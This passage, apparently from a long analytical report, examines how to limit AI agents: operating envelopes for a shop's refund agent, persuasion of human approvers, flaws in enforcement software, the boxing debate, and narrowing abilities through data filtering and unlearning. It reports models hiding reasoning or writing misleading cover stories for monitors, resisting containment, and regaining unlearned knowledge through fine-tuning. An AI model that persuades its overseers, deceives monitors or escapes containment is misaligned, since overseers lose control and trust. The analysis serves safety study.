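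Models have improved less at work that no program can mark. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is awkward for anyone relying on an envelope, because getting past a software check is probably one of the skills that improve quickly. An agent learns at once whether its attempt worked, but gets no such feedback when it decides whether a customer or a courier cracked a kettle.

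### Conversation as a channel

Developers have always let language models write text. In 2026 that text included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years. Text can also change what people do, and people can often do things the agent can't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the refund agent sends staff 20 notes a day asking for $900 refunds that they should refuse. If it persuades the supervisor one time in 20, the shop loses $900 a day. If a more persuasive model with the same tools succeeds one time in four, the shop loses $4,500 a day, almost as much as the daily cap allows through the refund tool.

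It is harder to say how fast persuasion improves with capability than how fast programming does. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, quotes an unnamed researcher who expects that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This is a forecast from someone close to the work, not an experimental result. Mills's sources also say that some of the most advanced internal models have already hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people who monitor it. If that is right, models could persuade their monitors through the text the monitors read.

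The skill needed may be modest. In Anthropic's exercise with the disguised prompt, a person wrote the email that got a colleague to run it. A model would only have to write ordinary emails as well as that person did, and it could send thousands.

Persuasion can get an agent past its envelope only if a person or program has the authority to grant an exception. Anthropic designed the first version of Cowork, its office agent, on this principle. The whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no component outside had that authority. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies, so a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user can get a command to run without it. Anthropic later moved part of Cowork out of the virtual machine because a startup fault made the whole product unusable, but the code that the agent executes still runs inside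 the machine.

The shop can't remove the supervisor, since some customers really are owed $900. It could show the supervisor the order record and the customer's photograph but not the agent's note. The supervisor would then spend longer on each case, and the agent would have less influence on the answer.

### Flaws in the checks, and who finds them first

Effect limits hold at any capability only if the software enforces them correctly. Capable models have found flaws in enforcement software, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its statement on a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The actual limit is therefore what the software lets through, which may be more than its developers intended, though a weak model may never discover the difference.

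Defenders can use the same skill. Let k be the number of flaws in the software around an agent that the agent could get at. Reviewers find and fix each one with probability d before release, and a misbehaving model finds each one that remains with probability a. The number of flaws it can use is then, on average,

$$k\,(1-d)\,a$$

Suppose an envelope has ten flaws, and the reviewers and the model each have a 0.2 chance of finding any given flaw. If the reviewers fix what they find, the model will find an expected 1.6 of the flaws they missed. That number rises to 2.5 if both chances improve to 0.5, then falls to 0.9 if both reach 0.9. It therefore rises before it falls even when the reviewers improve as fast as the model. If the reviewers are still at 0.5 when the model reaches 0.9, the number is 4.5. The formula treats the two chances as independent, but reviewers who use the same model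 would probably find the flaws it would find, leaving fewer for it.

Some evidence suggests that d is rising. After the port, Sumner's team put Bun through 11 rounds of AI security review. An automated tester has since run Bun's code for reading files and other inputs 100 billion times. It passes the bugs it finds to Claude, which has so far proposed about 15 fixes for people to review. Rust's compiler also rejects whole classes of memory error that the team used to hunt one by one. At Hugging Face, the security team was already using its own open-source models to reconstruct the attack when OpenAI made contact.

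But AI also raises k by writing so much new code. Claude Code, which checks what Claude may do on a user's computer, has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 2026. Claude wrote part of the software that its own permission checks run on. The sandbox, reassuringly, uses older operating system components.

Whoever gets a new model first has an advantage. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the damage it could do, and said it expected wider release of similar models as defenders strengthened critical systems. That plan depends on defence (d) rising before attack (a) does. A developer is well placed to achieve this because it can test its own software with an unreleased model, whereas a small company gets the model at the same time as its potential attackers.

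Containment can also hinder defenders. Companies that tried Cowork found that the virtual machine confining Claude also blocked their security monitoring. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, which is slower than monitoring live.

The refund agent needs little of this because it can only fill in three forms. That keeps k small, and one careful programmer can review the code behind the forms. An agent with a command line can reach far more software.

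### Limiting power instead of capability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued elsewhere that safety isn't a property of models, distinguish a system's capability from its power. They write that people became powerful more through their tools than through raw intelligence, and that the usual idea of "superintelligence" is incoherent once capability and power are distinguished. In their view, society can let capability grow while limiting power through audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers, least privilege and formal verification. According to a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

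Effect limits support this view best. The bank won't pay out more than the $5,000 in the refund account, however clever the agent is. The separation breaks down with channel limits. In the Bun port, a model gained power over a codebase that it already had permission to edit. Least privilege can still work, but the minimum privilege for one model may be excessive for the next, so somebody has to keep tightening it.

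Whether anyone can tighten the envelope fast enough depends on the speed of progress. The introduction to *AI as Normal Technology* rejects scenarios of very fast takeoff and, for that reason, does not look further ahead. The argument therefore assumes there is time to adjust, but with task lengths doubling every 3.6 months, there is less time than the essay's readers might have supposed in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that benchmark results aren't the same as effects in the world. The critical reply accepts this, and also that safety-critical industries adopt new tools slowly, but it still calls their view of AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong".

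The opposing view is the old boxing argument that no box can hold a system much cleverer than its builders. This is a concern only if the box has a channel that a clever enough system can exploit and the channel leads to something harmful. Every useful box has a channel, so the shop's best defence is to limit the harm that can be done through it. If the refund account is empty, the model can't get money out of it, however persuasive it is. But someone at the shop tops up the account each morning and reads messages, so a more capable model might persuade that person to add more.

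Mills's report is the strongest recent evidence for the pessimists. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told her that unreleased models have become hard, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of them think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. With that many sources, she is unlikely to have heard only from a disgruntled few. But Mills doesn't say how the tests confined the models, and "contain or control" covers both a model that gets past a barrier and one that ignores instructions. The channel limits on models being tested for research or hacking ability are typically a command line and a large budget. So the report bears much more on those agents than on an agent that acts through a refund form.

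In response, OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed part of a recent model's training for more security work. The companies are debating whether to reserve their strongest models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the fixed-permissions argument supports this. Developers inside these companies give their agents very wide permissions, enough at Anthropic to take down an internal service. Internal-only use would therefore put the strongest models behind the limits whose effectiveness depends most on how capable the model is.

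## Could the model's abilities be narrowed instead?

An operating envelope does not change the model's abilities, so a more capable model brings more skill to every channel the envelope leaves open. A developer could instead try to build a model that lacks the dangerous ability. Bostrom's stunting would weaken an AI in general, whereas developers now try to remove particular abilities and keep the rest. They can train a small model for one task, leave some subjects out of a large model's training data, or try to remove knowledge from a model that already has it.

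Successfully narrowing a model's abilities would support an inability claim, which says that the model can't do something even when people try to make it. Unlike an enforced limit, this claim is only as strong as the effort testers put into disproving it.

### A small model for one job

Developers usually make a specialised small model by fine-tuning a small general one, which means training it further on examples of the task, such as old complaints paired with the right decisions.

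The usual argument for narrowing a model's abilities is cost. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a computer chip for running language models, summarises estimates by Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, and that small models could handle 40–70% of the calls that three agent frameworks make to large ones. It also reports that an 8-billion-parameter model, trained to pick tools from a library of more than 10,000, beat a 402-billion-parameter general model on a tool-use test. In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025), a model with 350 million parameters beat versions of ChatGPT and Claude that have long since been replaced at calling tools.

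*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a working home-automation agent. The researchers split the agent's work into five steps and compared models on each. The table shows the percentage of cases that the best all-round small model and the strongest large model each got right.

| Step | Gemma4 26B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
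| Sort the user's request | 92 | 94 |
| Classify a command to a device | 96 | 93 |
| Choose the devices and actions | 95 | 99 |
| Plan a longer automation | 88 | 84 |
| Write the automation's code | 80 | 100 |

Only the gap in writing code is statistically significant. The small models in this test had no specialised training, so a specialised model might do even better.

Average scores hide a problem with the smallest models. When a request named a device that the building didn't have, the right response was to do nothing, but one small Gemma model switched something on or off in 87% of those cases. The smallest Qwen model avoided this only because it returned an empty list for all 116 device requests, including the 77 it should have carried out. A fixed schema would not have helped the other small models much, since 53 of the 70 wrong commands named a real device in the building.

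So a weaker model isn't necessarily more restrained. In the off-topic tests of single-purpose agents, smaller models also generally followed their written limits less well.

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared 16 small open models with GPT-5 on 30 tool-use tasks. The best small model passed 60.0% of runs and GPT-5 passed 59.6%. Both were nearly perfect when a task needed one tool call. When the next step depended on what a lookup returned, as it does for a refund, both passed only about half the time. On long plans with several constraints, the small model never succeeded and GPT-5 succeeded 10% of the time. Newer large models have probably widened this gap.

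If the shop trained a small model on its old complaints, it could hold some back for testing. A good result would be sound evidence of competence, but the same test would give equally sound evidence about a general model, because the narrow training only affects how likely the model is to pass.

The model may also be good at the job because its abilities are broad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose models as useful because they develop a broad range of knowledge and capabilities. To decide who cracked a kettle, the agent may have to read a complaint in broken Portuguese, know how couriers pack boxes, and notice that the customer's account doesn't fit the photograph. It would be hard to list in advance the general knowledge an agent doesn't need to handle refunds.

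Proponents can reply that an agent can use more than one model. Kasnesis and colleagues calculated that using Sonnet 5 only for planning and coding, with small models elsewhere, would score 93.9%, against 95.4% for Sonnet 5 throughout, at 18% of the cost. The shop could similarly give simple refunds to a small model and disputes to a large one. This would save money, but the agent would again include a large model with all its abilities, and that model would handle the cases where a mistake or a clever customer is most likely.

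### Leaving subjects out of the training data

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. If developers remove the text on a subject before pretraining, the model has much less to learn that subject from.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with facts related to biological weapons. They made a list of key terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. A strict filter deleted all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining collection. A looser one, which they used in a later stage of training, passed flagged documents to a small classifier that checked whether the content was a problem. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

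To avoid spreading dangerous information, the researchers tested the models on harmless facts that a person working on such weapons would also need. The standard test has four options per question, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

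To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training.

That attack is still modest, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more, but argue that good data may be the real obstacle. The research dataset they used for the attack and the test cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The difficulty of getting data would deter amateurs more than experts, but experts have less need of the model.

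Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so that a document about sweet potatoes with one sentence on vaccines would lose only the medical part. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The models trained on token-filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in the neighbouring field of biology. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

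Neither experiment shows that a filtered model is good at anything. Unchanged scores on other tests mean the filter did no measurable damage there, and O'Brien and colleagues say their models are weaker than others of the same size. If the refund agent gets 40% of disputes wrong, it would still get about 40% wrong without its knowledge of viruses.

### What Moonshot removed

Hacking is harder to separate from useful skills. The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that it announced in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

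| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but erased only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3 did. Its general gains in programming probably carried over to hacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as intertwined as attacking and defending software.

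It isn't a fair test of filtering from scratch, though. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with much more training, so it presumably still had whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining.

Moonshot also had the narrower aim of not extending what freely available models can do. By its own numbers it succeeded, because the full version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released one doesn't. An attacker who could already download DeepSeek's model gains little from Kimi K3.1 Pro. But narrowing every copy of one developer's model doesn't stop attackers from choosing another developer's.

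### Removing knowledge afterwards

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to make a finished model forget a subject, which is called unlearning. A leading method, RMU, fine-tunes the model on two sets of text, one about the unwanted subject and one about other things. It pushes the model's internal representation of the first set towards a random direction, so that later calculations can't use it, and keeps the representation of the second set as it was.

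Right after this treatment, the model does badly on the unwanted subject, but the knowledge tends to come back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes tests by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model treated with RMU on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. They concluded that existing methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it.

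Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the others. Retraining can't teach facts that aren't in the retraining data, so any that return must have been in the model all along. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites their finding that leading methods let more than 88% of the knowledge return. Knowledge can also return without a deliberate attack. *KUDA* (2026) notes that storing a model's numbers at lower precision, a common way to make it cheaper to run, can bring the information back.

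Filtering lasts longer in direct comparisons. Rathi and Radford found that an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical ability to a model trained with token removal as to one treated with RMU. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary text unrelated to the removed subject, as a company might when adapting a model to its own documents. The filtered models' scores on that subject didn't change, while circuit breaking, a method similar to unlearning, quickly stopped working.

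Unlearning is easier to defend when the developer keeps the model on its own servers and customers can't retrain it. Outsiders then can't use fine-tuning to recover what the model seemed to forget, though carefully worded prompts can still recover some of it.

### Hazards that come from knowing too little

The best argument for narrowing a model's abilities is that it also limits deployments with no envelope. A criminal can run an open-weight model without one, but that copy will still lack any facts missing from the original. Model-level rules, such as the EU's duties for the largest developers, can therefore require a safeguard that no shop could provide.

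But filtering works mainly for harms that need particular knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering toxic text has been much less successful than filtering scientific text, and has sometimes left models easier to provoke. They suspect that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with crime needs no precise knowledge. Filtering by key terms would not stop the refund agent from paying $115 twice.

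Narrowing a model's abilities may even make some harms worse. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still answered health questions, but their answers were about a tenth as likely to be correct, and one linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease. If the shop's agent ran on such a model, it could still reply to a customer with a burn, and its advice could be worse than before.

Refusal training reduces this problem. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions, the model trained with medical tokens removed declined them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining more of the other questions. It probably only had to notice that the words were unfamiliar. A model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Even a reliable refusal has a drawback here, since the most useful reply to someone with a scald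 might be correct first aid.

### Tools and documents can bring it back

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a layperson could not answer without a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking was a better defense in this case because it also disrupts the model's use of information in the prompt. Combining the two methods protected against more attacks than either did alone, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

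An agent with web search can fetch such text itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, gives this as a reason why training alone can't guarantee that a model lacks an ability. Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that a large enough model might learn a forbidden subject from a few examples that slipped through the filter, or from a few search results.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can find the right document could read it without the model. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a plan that draws on fifty papers, where the attacker wants the model's help combining them. Rathi and Radford make a stronger argument that a model working out an unfamiliar subject as it goes will write long chains of reasoning, which give a monitor much more to detect than a short answer from memory. However, this doesn't help when a criminal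 runs a copy of the model on their own computer, where nobody is monitoring it.

For a model on the developer's servers, the gap can even be useful. The developer could keep dangerous biology out of the model and connect it to a database of that material only for vetted researchers. Rathi and Radford similarly suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted users. They found that a developer could add the missing material back with fairly little compute, without retraining from scratch.

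In that arrangement, the claim that the model can't do something depends on an envelope that limits what data reaches it. The refund agent has no web search and sees only one customer's orders, so the only way to give it a manual is to paste one into the chat. The shop could prevent most of that by capping messages at 2,000 characters and limiting how many a customer can send.
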